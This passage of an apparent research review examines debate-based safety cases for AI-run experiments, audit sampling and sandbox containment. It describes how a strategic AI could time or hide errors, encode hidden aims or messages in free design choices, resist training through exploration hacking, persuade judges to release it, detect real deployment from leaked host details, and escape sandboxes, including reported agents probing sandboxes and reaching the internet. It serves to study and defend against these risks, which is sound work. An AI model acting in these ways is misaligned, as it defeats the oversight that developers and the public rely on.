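They listed three ways for the agent to cause an unacceptable outcome: sabotaging research with a false paper, sending out malicious code with its results, and escaping from the data centre. They worked through only the first, where *Z* could well be large. To sabotage research, the agent would have to fake data or design misleading experiments without arousing suspicion, and then get a false paper past all *n* debates. They suggested that a similar argument, or a different one, might cover the other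 two, but a single successful program might be enough for an escape. The sketch assumes that the data centre is secure, which debate training does not ensure.

### How many bad experiments would it take?

Suppose ε is 0.001 and the system runs 10,000 experiments. On average, 10 of them will be bad. If errors are independent, the chance that none is bad is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.0045%. So if *Z* is 1, the chance of a disaster is about 99.995%.

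To keep that risk under 1%, (1 − ε)^10,000 has to be above 0.99, so ε can be at most about one in a million. An error rate that low would be hard to confirm by testing. Even if errors were independent, developers would need to run about three million experiments with no bad ones to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a million. They would also need to know that the system behaves the same way in testing as in use.

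The risk falls quickly as *Z* rises, as long as bad actions can't add up from one period to the next. The table divides the 10,000 experiments into 100 periods of 100, with a reset after every period.

| Bad experiments needed, *Z* | Chance of reaching *Z* in a given period | Chance of reaching *Z* in at least one of the 100 periods | Chance of reaching *Z* if bad experiments add up across all periods |
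|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 99.995% | 99.995% |
| 2 | 0.46% | 37% | 99.95% |
| 3 | 0.015% | 1.5% | 99.7% |
| 4 | 0.0004% | 0.04% | 99% |

With effective resets, a disaster that needs four bad experiments has a 0.04% chance of happening. Without them, the chance is 99%, and *Z* would have to be at least 19 to bring it below 1%. If one bad experiment is enough to cause a disaster, the resets make no difference. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that a system might interfere with the resets, and that separate copies might coordinate without communicating because each could predict what the others would do.

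The risk also depends on what counts as one action, which the paper leaves as an open question. If ε is 0.1% per action and each experiment involves 50 actions, then 4.9% of experiments will contain at least one bad action.

Independence is the most doubtful assumption in this calculation. It may be reasonable for accidental mistakes, but a strategic system can choose when to make its errors. Suppose all 100 experiments are bad in one period out of a thousand, and every experiment is good in the rest. The average error rate is still 0.001, but the chance of at least one disastrous period in 100 is 9.5%, even if a disaster needs four bad experiments, or all 100. That is about 260 times the figure for *Z* = 4 in the table. When *Z* is 1, correlation lowers the chance of disaster from near certainty to 9.5%. But a strategic system could also save its few errors for the experiments that would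 do the most damage, and a limit on the number of errors would not prevent this.

Buhl and colleagues suggested that the errors the judge misses might be inconsequential, because people may be less likely to miss severe errors than minor ones. They called this plausible but offered no evidence for it.

### Correct designs chosen for the wrong reasons

Even a perfect count of wrong outputs would miss some harmful experiments. Many designs can answer the same question equally well. In the code example, the proposer chooses which tasks to use, how many times to run each one and which software packages to load. These choices, which the task leaves open, are called free parameters. A dishonest proposer can set them so that the experiment answers the question and also serves the proposer's own ends.

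*Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) calls this the exploitable search problem. An agent receives an input *x* and produces an output *y*, which earns a visible reward *R*(*x*, *y*) between 0 and 1. The agent earns nearly the highest average reward that any efficient agent could, but it also has a hidden aim, such as maximising a secret second reward, *S*, or passing on a hidden message through its choice of *y*. The problem is to design a game that prevents this without lowering the average visible reward much.

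A few free choices are enough to create a problem. Ten yes-or-no choices give 2^10 = 1,024 designs. Suppose they all look equally good to the judge, but 10 of them would help a later attack. An honest designer picking at random would choose one of those 10 about 1% of the time, while a dishonest one could pick one every time. Either way, the judge would see a correct answer to its question.

One remedy is to make the agent choose at random. Rewarding variety may not achieve this, because the agent could vary only the names in its program and keep the harmful part. Pfau and Irving also considered a standard computer science technique that computes a *k*-bit code from each design and accepts only designs whose code is all zeros. With 10 bits, an agent would need about 1,024 attempts to find one. A long program might need thousands of bits, and no efficient method could then find an acceptable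 design.

They proposed a zero-sum game between two players, Alice and Bob:

1. Both receive the task. Bob chooses a test that labels some outputs "evil", and does not show it to Alice.
2. Alice produces an output.
3. If Bob's test does not label it evil, Alice wins.
4. If the test does label it evil, Bob wins only if he can produce an output that scores about as well and that the test does not label evil.

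In the code example, Alice writes a program that compares the two cheating rates. Suppose short and long tasks work equally well, but Alice secretly benefits from short ones. If she always uses short tasks, Bob can label short tasks evil, write an equally good program with long tasks, and win every time. Alice does best by choosing each kind half the time, so she gets the tasks that benefit her in half the debates instead of all.

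Now suppose Bob labels as evil any program that runs both models on the same tasks. Alice's program does this, but she wins because Bob cannot write a comparably good program that avoids it. Using different tasks for each model would make the comparison unfair. The game therefore discourages predictable, arbitrary choices but not choices that the question requires.

With 1,024 equally good designs, Bob's best strategy is to label all but one evil and choose the exception at random. Alice's best response is to choose uniformly among all the designs. Pfau and Irving proved a result of this kind for players with unlimited computing power. To turn it into a safety guarantee, they assumed that every bad output has a good one nearby with a similar visible reward. Under that assumption, at least half of Alice's outputs are good, which was their modest target.

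Real models can't search every design, so Pfau and Irving suggested making Bob's tests short written prompts, such as "use long tasks". The test would label an output evil if a language model assigned it a lower probability with the prompt than without it. No short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming of variables, so Alice would gain nothing from such variety. Pfau and Irving warned that Alice and Bob might collude if they had the same bad aims.

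Much of the disagreement in the comments was about whether Bob has the right incentives. One commenter objected that if Alice always behaved well, Bob could reverse his tests and label good behaviour evil. Alice would then do best by behaving badly half the time, even if she would never have done so otherwise. An author replied that Bob would prefer more specific tests to a simple reversal. He also argued that an output serving many harmful aims at once would be visibly bad and so would earn less reward.

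He then distinguished three levels of safety. The weakest is that Alice's outputs cover the reasonable range of experiments, the next is that they don't keep serving the same hidden aim, and the strongest is that they almost never serve any harmful aim. He thought the first two were achievable but doubted that the third was for hidden flaws in code. Preventing a single disastrous experiment would require the third. In the example with 1,024 designs, perfect randomness would still select a harmful one about 98 times in 10,000 experiments. Randomness would make a long campaign harder to coordinate, but it would not prevent a disaster that needs only one attempt.

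Another objection was that ordinary training could already deal with bad research advice, because a judge comparing two answers should prefer the one that mentions a problem the other missed. The reply was that comparison fails when nobody can explain the problem in terms a human would recognise, or when the harm builds up over many steps that each look acceptable.

The same critic preferred training the model to stay close to what a careful human would do at each point in the task. The author who replied said this could keep the model's ability near human level and would need a continuing supply of human work. He agreed it might be the better method if that work were cheap.

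One author said it was hard to estimate how close the game was to working, but he described a way to test it. Researchers would train a model to write code with vulnerabilities and then train it on the game. If its rate of vulnerabilities returned to normal after a reasonable amount of training, he would be fairly confident that the method was useful. Searches up to autumn 2026 found no published result of this test.

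### What the safety case has yet to prove

Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong argument from their sketch. One major gap is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a high-reward strategy because it does not want training to reinforce it. A debater might never use a good counterargument that it wants to keep from humans. The sketch therefore needs an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the model isn't passing up much reward. One idea is to freeze Alice and train Bob further against her. If her reward does not fall much, she was probably already playing about as well as she could. In experiments for *Exploration Hacking* (2026), Jang, Falck and colleagues deliberately created models that could resist training through exploration hacking, and concluded that it was a possible failure for sufficiently capable models.

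An exploration guarantee would help against a debater that keeps quiet about its opponent's flaws, because the debater would normally earn more reward by exposing them. But if an experiment can hijack the rewards, the guarantee could make things worse, because a debater that tries every profitable strategy will eventually try the hijack. Buhl and colleagues make the general point that more exploration does not necessarily help when the reward is bad.

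There has been more progress on obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater can find. A July 2026 revision of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* corrected an error in its main theorem. Under the corrected theorem, an honest debater can count on winning with a true claim only if it has a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not change much when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. If no stable argument is available, the method rejects the claim.

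Wrongly rejecting an experiment is safer than wrongly approving one, but it could block many useful experiments. Suppose a program is safe only if 100 independent parts are all safe. If each part is 99.9% likely to be safe, the whole program is about 90% likely to be safe. If each is 99% likely, the whole program is only about 37% likely. A tiny disagreement about each part can therefore change whether the program is judged safe. The theorem's guarantee against dishonest claims is also only about winning on average, so, like any other low error rate, it may not be enough when one experiment could be disastrous.

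Human error may be even harder to deal with. Random mistakes by judges should average out during training, but systematic ones would teach the debaters which bad arguments judges accept. Buhl and colleagues expected getting good human input to be one of the most challenging parts of the case. They proposed using trial debates on questions with known answers as evidence, although judges who do well on those might do worse on other questions. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) uses such debates to examine whether deliberate rhetorical strategies give one side an advantage.

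Work with AI judges has produced mixed results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies models that learn from another AI's judgements. When the judge was deliberately weakened, its assessments were more stable during training if it heard a critic as well as the proposer, and letting the proposer answer the critic helped further. With this rebuttal, training with the weak judge led to nearly the same accuracy as training with a normal judge and no rebuttal. But *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites another 2026 study in which debaters became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge. Elasky and colleagues said their own experiments tested only a narrow prerequisite of the debate safety case.

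Commenters also questioned the overall plan when UK AISI, the government institute where the sketch's authors worked, posted a version online. One argued that a full solution to exploration hacking would contain most of the difficulty of alignment, because it would have to make an AI reveal any secret that humans could verify, even a password it could never have been expected to guess in training. Another thought that the debaters and the simulated judge would together persuade a human to let them out. One author agreed that claim 4 was the weakest part and said they had not put enough emphasis on the possibility that the safeguards would not be kept in place. They had spent less time on that claim because they eventually wanted to replace it with a case for high-stakes settings.

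In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticised the wider practice of writing such cases for AI because it concentrates on whether a finished system is safe to deploy. They pointed out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests. Engineers first try to eliminate a hazard, and if they can't, they reduce its likelihood or severity. Debate training mainly reduces the likelihood of a bad experiment. Changing the experiment so that its worst outcome is minor would reduce the severity, which would raise *Z* in the sketch.

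### Extending the argument to high stakes

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their argument fails in high-stakes settings. Claim 4 is false by definition, because a few errors are enough to cause a disaster. Claim 3 also fails, because developers can't rely on retraining the system after a mistake. Developers would have to show in advance that the model was not pretending to be honest during training and would not behave differently in an unfamiliar situation.

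They had two ideas for extending it. The first was that evidence for the first two claims might also support the others. For example, a method for finding situations where a model would behave badly could be used both to check its training and to prepare it for use. The second was to debate candidate actions before anyone carries them out, and to generate many candidates to reduce the expected loss further. They thought the second idea might repair claim 3 but would only partly repair claim 4, and said they were far from confident in either idea.

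Checking proposals first works well for experiments, because a proposal does nothing until someone runs it. Suppose one proposal in a thousand is bad, and three independent checks each catch 90% of the bad ones. About one proposal in a million would be both bad and approved, which is roughly the rate needed to keep the risk under 1% over 10,000 experiments. But if all three checks miss the same tenth of the bad proposals, the rate rises to one in ten thousand. Over 10,000 experiments, that gives a 63% chance of at least one disaster, which would be a strong reason to refuse the experiments.

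## How many disputed experiments actually have to be run?

The executor can lower the risk by running fewer experiments, as well as by checking proposals more carefully. In the earlier case of 10,000 experiments, where a single bad one causes a disaster, running all of them makes a disaster nearly certain. If the judge could settle the same disputes with 100 experiments chosen at random, the chance of a disaster would fall to 9.5%.

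Debate may make this possible because the threat of a test can deter a debater from lying, which may leave nothing to test.

### How an unused test can keep debaters honest

The simplest model of this is Kovařík and Carey's feature debate, in which a world is a list of numbers, called features, and the judge can check only one of them. The debaters answer a question about some function of the features, such as the average of the first ten. After the arguments, the judge estimates the answer, and the debater whose answer is closer to that estimate gets the higher reward.

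Suppose feature 7 is 0.2 and a debater claims it is 0.9. The opponent can ask the judge to check that feature. One check is enough, however many false claims the debater has made, because the opponent chooses which claim to check. If the debaters foresee this, neither lies about a feature, and the judge never has to check. Kovařík and Carey therefore left such lies out of the rest of their analysis.

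Irving and colleagues built a website where people can play a similar game. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see. The debaters can say anything, but each may reveal only one pixel per game. If Alice says that a pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win. If he doesn't reveal it, he has in effect admitted that she is right. In informal games, lying was extremely difficult as long as the players knew how to play. Irving and colleagues left a formal experiment to future work.

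This works only if the opponent recognises the lie and the dispute comes down to something that one test can settle. Some questions can't be narrowed down that way. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of features equal 1. If the judge knows every relevant feature except one, that last feature can still change the answer. Kovařík and Carey proved that when a question depends on just one more feature than each debater has turns to reveal, the outcome can be as wrong as possible, even though every argument is true.

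### Committing to predictions

In the code example, suppose the proposer's program would run the old and new models (before and after the change in training) on 1,000 tasks, five times each, for a total of 10,000 runs. Before anyone starts it, the judge asks both debaters to write down what it will report. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

The proposer and the opponent both predict that the old model will cheat on 20% of the tasks. For the new model, the proposer predicts 10% and the opponent predicts 18%. Since they agree about the old model, the judge can accept their figure and test only the new one, which removes half the runs. If they had also agreed about the new model, there would have been nothing to run.

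Commitment also stops a debater from changing its story to fit the evidence. In the digit game, making the liar name its false digit at the start raised the honest debater's win rate by about 15 percentage points when the judge saw six pixels, and by about 25 points, from 59.7% to 85.2%, when the judge saw only four. Commitment therefore helped more when the judge had less evidence. This is encouraging for a judge who wants to run few tests, but it was a small experiment on images of digits.

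### Finding the smallest decisive test

The judge now only needs to find out which of two predictions is closer to the new model's cheating rate, rather than measure that rate precisely. About 200 runs on randomly chosen tasks would distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 18%, with roughly a 5% chance of error.

The debaters can narrow the dispute further by saying where their predictions differ. Suppose that in a fifth of the tasks the new model can see the tests that will grade its work. Both debaters predict that it will cheat on 5% of the tasks with hidden tests. On those with visible tests, the proposer predicts 30% and the opponent 70%. These figures produce the overall rates of 10% and 18%, so the debaters disagree only about the tasks with visible tests.

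The executor picks 15 of those tasks at random and runs the new model once on each. If the model cheats on eight or more, the opponent wins. If either debater's prediction is correct, the wrong debater wins 5% of the time.

The executor can also stop as soon as eight runs have had the same outcome. Kovařík and Carey describe a similar rule for debates in which each argument is independent evidence and the debaters present their strongest arguments first. The judge can stop once the losing side could no longer change the result, even if all its remaining arguments were as strong as its last one.

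| What the executor runs | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| The full proposal, with both models | 10,000 |
| The new model only, since the debaters agree about the old one | 5,000 |
| Enough random tasks to distinguish 10% from 18% | About 200 |
| Random tasks with visible tests, to distinguish 30% from 70% | 15 |
| The same test, stopped when one side has eight results | 8 to 15, about 11 on average |

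The smaller test also gives the proposer fewer free parameters to exploit, because the proposer no longer chooses the tasks. The test may be simple enough for the executor to write the program itself. If the executor still uses the proposer's program, cutting the number of runs may not help much, because a hostile program might escape in a single run.

**Both debaters can be wrong.** Suppose both predicted that the new model would cheat on 5% of the tasks with hidden tests, but it actually cheats on 20%. If it cheats on 30% of the others, its overall rate is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 30% = 22%. The proposer would probably win the 15-run test, and the judge would conclude that the change had halved cheating when it had slightly increased it. Shared mistakes are especially likely if the debaters are copies of one model. A judge can guard against them by occasionally testing a prediction that nobody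 disputes.

### Using old data, simulations and proxies

Sometimes the executor can avoid running the proposed experiment. The company in the code example may already have records of the new model at work. Reading them is much safer than running a new program, but a debater that has seen the records can propose the ones that favour it. The judge in a feature debate makes the mistake of treating evidence as if nobody had selected it strategically. It is better for the executor to choose the records at random after both debaters have committed to their predictions.

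A simulation can show that a proposed test would be uninformative. AutoCog, for instance, simulated what each rival theory predicted before recruiting anyone. But a simulation contains only what its designers put into it, so it can't reveal an enzyme's unknown weakness.

A proxy is a smaller or safer test that stands in for the real one. Kovařík and Carey similarly describe experiments as a source of information that takes fewer resources but may be less reliable. Their example is a person who compares two restaurants' menus to judge which restaurant they would enjoy more.

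In the laboratory example, technicians could warm a drop of enzyme solution instead of a full vat. The drop might answer the question about the enzyme, but it loses heat much faster than a vat, so it couldn't show whether the vat would overheat. The features that make a proxy safe often also make it differ from the real experiment. The debaters should therefore agree beforehand that the proxy's result will decide the dispute. If they can't, they will have to debate whether the proxy is a fair substitute, and the judge may need evidence from earlier cases in which someone ran both the proxy and the full experiment.

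### Testing only a random sample

The judge can also leave most disputes untested, as a tax authority audits only some tax returns. Suppose a lie gains a debater *G* if nobody tests it and costs *L* if someone does, both compared with telling the truth. If the judge tests a fraction *p* of disputes, the lie's expected benefit is (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*. Testing deters the lie when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*,

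which is the same as *p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*). The table applies this to 10,000 disputes, again supposing that one proposed experiment in a thousand is bad.

| Cost of an exposed lie, *L* | Test rate must exceed | Experiments run | Chance of running at least one bad experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *G* | 1 in 2 | 5,000 | 99.3% |
| 9*G* | 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 99*G* | 1 in 100 | 100 | 9.5% |
| 999*G* | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1% |

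A heavy penalty therefore makes a large difference, but ordinary debate rewards don't include one. A debater choosing its answer at the start might expect 0 from honesty, +1 from a successful lie and −1 from an exposed one. *G* and *L* are then both 1, so the judge has to test more than half of all disputes to deter lying. Once a debater has committed to a false answer, it expects −1 from honesty, the same as from an exposed lie, so *L* is 0 and it will lie at any test rate below 100%. If the judge instead scores an exposed lie at −10, *G* is 2 and *L* is 9 for this debater, and a test rate above 2/11, or about 18%, is enough.

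If a test catches only half of all lies, the judge has to run it twice as often, so with *L* = 99*G* the rate must exceed 2%. If the test also wrongly flags 5% of honest debaters, an honest debater's expected loss at a 2% rate is 0.02 × 0.05 × 99*G*, or about a tenth of *G*, which the debater could probably tolerate.

The debaters must not know in advance which disputes the judge will test, or they can lie in the rest. The judge should therefore draw the sample of disputes to test after both debaters have committed to their predictions.

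Rare tests may also train a model poorly. The audit condition assumes that a debater knows the odds and calculates its expected reward, whereas a model in training learns from the rewards it actually receives. If it lies in 100 of 10,000 debates and the judge tests 1% of all debates, the judge will catch about one lie. That one large penalty may not outweigh the rewards from the 99 successful lies until training has run for much longer.

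Random checks can also verify a single conclusion that rests on many measurements. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) studied proofs in which one untrusted AI system, without an opponent, tries to convince a weaker verifier. Some of the AI system's computation depends on answers from an outside source. They showed that the verifier can spot-check these answers when the conclusion would still hold if a small share of them were wrong. In one version, the number of checks is roughly inversely proportional to that share.

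The full proofs are much more complicated, but the basic idea is simple. Suppose a conclusion rests on 10,000 reported measurements and would still hold if up to 100 of them were wrong. If more than 100 are wrong, repeating 300 chosen at random has at least a 95% chance of finding one. In the more general version of the method, the AI system has to commit to its answers first so that it can't adapt them to the verifier's choices. But random checks aren't enough if any single measurement could change the conclusion, as in the question about whether the number of features is odd. Chen and colleagues suggested adding redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. For experiments, this means more runs, which partly defeats the purpose.

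### What doubly-efficient debate proves

With an opponent to find the error, the judge needs far fewer checks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved this for computations that follow fixed instructions and sometimes consult an oracle, which stands for human judgement or another outside source. In the simplest version, the oracle always gives the same answer to the same query:

1. Alice writes out every step of the computation, including what she says the oracle would answer.
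2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The verifier checks only that step, which takes at most one oracle query.

If Alice's final answer is false, at least one step is wrong, and an honest Bob can find it by doing the computation himself. If every step is correct, any step Bob points to will pass the check. This is why the number of queries the verifier makes doesn't increase with the length of the computation. The method is "doubly efficient" because the verifier does little work and the honest debater does only slightly more than it would to solve the problem alone. The honest debater wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

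Debate can sometimes replace an experiment. If the debaters disagree about the output of an ordinary program that uses no randomness and no outside data, the executor doesn't need to run it. Alice writes out the program's steps, Bob disputes one, and the judge checks that step by hand.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the verifier has to read around 20 bits of a debate when the input is a million bits long. Most of those bits only tell the verifier where to look, so the figure does not mean 20 experiments. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and it is an open question how queries about human values would change the total.

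An experiment can formally take the oracle's place, since the oracle in the 2023 paper can stand for any outside feedback. But the small number of queries includes only the verifier's, and the debaters have to predict the oracle's answers themselves. A language model may predict human judgements well because it has read a great deal about what people think, but it may have no such basis for predicting how a new enzyme behaves. If the debaters have to run experiments to prepare their arguments, those experiments add to the total, and the executor may no longer be supervising them.

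The theorem also assumes a reliable oracle, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens if the oracle answers some queries incorrectly. A faulty instrument can make an experiment's result wrong, and a dangerous experiment can damage the laboratory needed for the next test.

### Noisy results

Many experiments give different results each time. The new model may cheat on a task in one run and not in the next. In section 5.9 of the 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues explained why this makes it a problem to check only one step at a time. Suppose a process makes 100 random choices, each with even odds. A dishonest debater can write a record in which every choice goes the way it wants. Each step is plausible, but the complete record would occur about once in 10³⁰ attempts.

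One solution is to fix the random numbers in advance, but Irving and colleagues thought real debaters probably couldn't learn to predict the result, especially in a chaotic system. Another is for the opponent to present a second plausible record that leads to a different conclusion. But a dishonest opponent could do the same against a fair record, and they left the problem open.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed an answer in 2023. At each step, Alice states the probability of an outcome before anyone knows whether it will occur. Each debater then gives a number between 0 and 1, meant to be random, without seeing the other's. The fractional part of the sum decides the outcome. If either debater chose its number at random, the other can't control the result. Bob can then object only that Alice's stated probability is wrong.

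One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects to her estimate, the verifier asks a number of people. Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

The difficulty is the number of people, which doesn't grow with the length of the computation but does grow with the square of *K*, a measure of how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in the oracle's probabilities. When *K* is 1, the published protocol checks whether Alice's probability is within 1/600 of the verifier's estimate. This takes about 20 million samples, which is far too many if each one is a laboratory measurement. The proof only required a fixed number of samples, however large, so a practical version might need far fewer.

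As a rule, halving the difference that a test has to detect quadruples the number of runs. The code example needed only 15 runs because the debaters' predictions were 40 percentage points apart. If they had predicted overall rates of 10% and 11%, the judge would have needed about 10,000 runs, as many as in the original proposal. It would often be better to call such a debate a draw.

A debater can also exploit this by biasing many predictions, each by less than a test can detect. Holland and colleagues proposed looking for errors that persist in one direction over several rounds. This narrows the range of biases that can go unnoticed, but the verifier has to do more work.

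### A test that the executor would refuse

Every method that relies on the threat of a test assumes that the executor would run the test. Suppose the debaters disagree about how the new model would behave with unrestricted internet access, and everyone knows that the executor will never allow that experiment. The test rate for the disputed claim is 0, so the audit condition fails however large the penalty is. How to score such a debate is a separate problem.

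The average test rate doesn't show whether some kinds of dispute are never tested. If the judge tests 2% of all disputes but never those with the most dangerous experiments, a debater can lie about those and be truthful about everything the executor would test. A safer proxy experiment would restore some of the threat of being tested, provided that its result transfers to the real one. Otherwise, the executor needs good enough containment to be willing to run the real experiment.

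## How is untrusted code contained, and has containment held?

Before running a debater's program, the executor needs good reason to think that the program can't affect anything outside its sandbox. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper about sandboxes for AI coding agents, distinguishes two boundaries. One separates the sandbox from its host, the computer it runs on, and protects the host's files and programs. The other separates the sandbox from every other machine, keeping private data in and protecting outsiders from attack. A sandbox can be strong at one boundary and weak at the other.

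Prasakis designed for the case where an agent, whether hostile, tricked or mistaken, already controls everything inside the sandbox. Much the same assumption underlies an executor that treats a debater as untrusted.

### Five layers of isolation

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the computer's memory, files and devices, and programs have to send it requests, known as system calls, to use them. A hostile program may be able to take over the machine by exploiting a flaw in how the kernel handles one of these requests. Types of sandbox differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel an untrusted program can reach. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

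| Layer | How it works | What the executor has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Process limits | The program runs directly on the host, and the kernel restricts its files, memory and system calls | The host's kernel, and whoever wrote the restrictions |
| Container | The program gets its own view of the files and network but still uses the host's kernel | The host's kernel and the container software |
| User-space kernel | A substitute kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, handles most system calls itself | The substitute, and the smaller part of the host's kernel that it uses |
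| Small virtual machine (microVM) | The program runs in a simulated computer with its own stripped-down kernel | The virtual machine monitor, which is the host software that runs the simulated computer |
| Separate hardware with no network | The program runs on a physical computer that does nothing else | The people and devices that carry data in and out |

Process limits take little effort to set up, but it is easy to leave something out. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers, including a study of 1,709 real lists of forbidden commands. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable, depending on the kind of bypass. A list of permitted commands is safer, because anything its author forgets stays blocked.

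Containers start quickly and are convenient, but a single flaw in the shared kernel may be enough for an escape. Rashidi also describes a benchmark on which capable AI models found and exploited known kinds of weakness in containers. A microVM has its own small kernel, and a hostile program that breaks it still has to get through the virtual machine monitor. Amazon's cloud service uses microVMs to run its customers' untrusted code.

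Separate hardware also prevents attacks that depend on two programs sharing a processor. Even a program that takes over the whole computer cannot spread to other computers. The offline data centre in the debate safety case applies this idea on a larger scale.

The order is only a rough guide. Prasakis accepts that containers are weaker than microVMs but points out that other comparisons depend on the threat, and that a good design can be implemented badly. Executors can combine layers, for example by running a container inside a microVM on an offline machine.

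Many people run AI coding agents without a sandbox. In an informal survey by Prasakis, 68 of the 80 respondents used these agents, and fewer than 40% of those 68 ran them in a sandbox. The exact figure means little because most respondents came from Prasakis's own university and professional contacts. Inconvenience was a common reason for not using a sandbox, and an executor in a hurry would also be tempted to skip it.

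### Choosing a sandbox

UK AISI released a free set of sandboxing tools in August 2025, along with guidance on how much isolation a test needs. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* classifies isolation along three axes:

- **Tooling:** which tools the AI model can use, and whether it can run code at all.
- **Host:** how well the sandbox prevents the model from escaping to or damaging the computer underneath.
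- **Network:** which outside systems the model can reach, including the internet.

The axes are separate because a test may need a lot of freedom on one and none on another. In the code example, the program has to run code, so the executor can't be strict about tooling, but it can compensate by using a microVM and blocking the network. AISI's tools include containers for simple tests, a system for managing larger groups of containers, and full virtual machines for high-risk tests. The guidance leaves the choice to the senior staff and technical leads responsible for each test.

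AISI's software, Inspect, also keeps the AI model outside the sandbox. When the model requests a command, Inspect runs it in the sandbox and collects the output. A debate could use the same arrangement to keep the debaters and the record of who won away from the untrusted program. AISI warned that agents might one day attack Inspect from inside the sandbox, but in August 2025 its main concern was that agents would damage infrastructure by accident. It was still researching defences against models that deliberately attack their sandboxes.

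### How five sandbox products compare

Rashidi found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) is an exception. It measured how well five products, installed with default settings on the same type of server, separated untrusted code from the host.

| Product | Type | Kinds of system call made to the host | Host details leaked, out of 28 | Risky features reachable, out of 14 |
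|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis | MicroVM | 8 | 1 | 12 |
| e2b | MicroVM | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| microsandbox | MicroVM | 25 | 0 | 11 |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 41 | 2 | 5 |
| Daytona | Container | 62 | 10 | 11 |

The first measurement counts the different kinds of request that the isolating software sent to the host's kernel while a small data-analysis program ran. Fewer kinds mean less of the kernel is exposed. The three microVMs sent the fewest kinds and the container sent the most.

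The second measurement shows how much information a program can obtain about the host, such as its processor model or the serial numbers of its disks. Leaking this information doesn't amount to an escape, but it could help a program designed to deceive detect when it is running on the executor's real machine. The program could then behave well in a trial elsewhere and badly in the actual experiment.

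The third measurement covers 14 features that past attacks on Linux systems have used. The earlier pattern does not hold here, because arrakis did worse than the container and microsandbox did no better. Reaching a feature does not necessarily mean an attack will succeed, since that also depends on the version of the kernel inside the sandbox and on the other protections around it.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov chose not to combine their measurements into one ranking, and the results support that decision. The products are also imperfect representatives of their types. Daytona starts its containers in a privileged mode that switches off several protections, so a container product that left them on would do better on some measures. But most of Daytona's leaks come from sharing the host's kernel, which every container does.

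Products in the comparison also differed widely in how quickly they adopted security fixes. When researchers and developers coordinated the announcement of a flaw, the underlying engine usually had a fix the same day. But some products took more than 471 days to adopt newer versions, and the default engine version for people who run e2b on their own servers had not changed in 399 days. An executor should therefore keep the sandbox itself up to date, while freezing the versions of the software used in an experiment so that both debaters can inspect exactly what will run.

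A clean record can be misleading too. The engine in microsandbox had no published vulnerabilities, but it also had no public programme of fuzzing (feeding software large numbers of odd inputs to find bugs), and no academic study had examined it. The lack of published vulnerabilities may mean that the engine is very secure or that people haven't looked hard enough.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov's comparison does not cover attacks on the software that controls the sandboxes or attacks that use unpublished flaws. They also assumed that the operator trusts its own infrastructure. In July 2026, AI agents used unpublished flaws in that kind of infrastructure to reach the internet, so a perfect score would not have ruled out the incident.

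### Running the code example safely

Suppose the judge has approved the smallest version of the code example. The executor will give the new model 15 randomly chosen tasks with visible tests and count how many times it cheats. The executor can't trust either the proposer's program, which decides whether each piece of work counts as cheating, or the new model, which writes and runs its own software while attempting the tasks.

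The executor can keep the new model outside the sandbox, as Inspect does, and send its commands into a fresh microVM for each task. It then passes the finished work to the proposer's program in another microVM. A practitioner guide from AI Engineer recommends describing a sandbox by what may enter, what may leave, what resources the program may use and what remains afterwards. Applying this to the experiment gives six steps.

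| Step | Threat it addresses | Experiments it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy in fixed versions of all software and data beforehand | Code that changes after inspection, or a software supplier that offers a way out | Programs that have to download something as they run |
| 2. Provide no passwords or access keys | A program that acts with the executor's authority | Tests on private accounts, paid services or company systems |
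| 3. Block all outbound network traffic | Attacks on outsiders, stolen data and requests for outside help | Tests on live websites or real users |
| 4. Fix the time, computing power and memory | Runaway programs and long searches for a weakness | Long training runs, and effects that appear only at large scale |
| 5. Export one number | Data or messages hidden in the output | Open-ended studies in which people need to read what the model did |
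| 6. Erase the sandbox | Files or messages left for a later run | Studies that continue from the state of an earlier run |

In step 1, the executor should take the software from its own approved list. If the proposer supplied the software, every package would be another free parameter. The executor can also compute a digital fingerprint of the complete set of files. The opponent inspects files with that fingerprint, and the executor checks it again just before the run. A match shows that nobody has replaced the program since the inspection, but not that the program is safe.

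Steps 2 and 3 limit the damage if the sandbox fails, because an escaped program can do much less without keys or a connection. The steps also rule out some of the most interesting experiments, including one that could settle the earlier dispute about how the new model would behave with unrestricted internet access. The executor could copy a few websites into the sandbox, but the debaters might disagree about whether the model behaves the same way on copies.

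There is some evidence for step 4. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that agents in its cybersecurity tests were more likely to probe their sandboxes the longer they worked. A time limit that is generous for 15 small tasks may be too short for a systematic search for flaws, but it won't stop a program that already includes an exploit for one.

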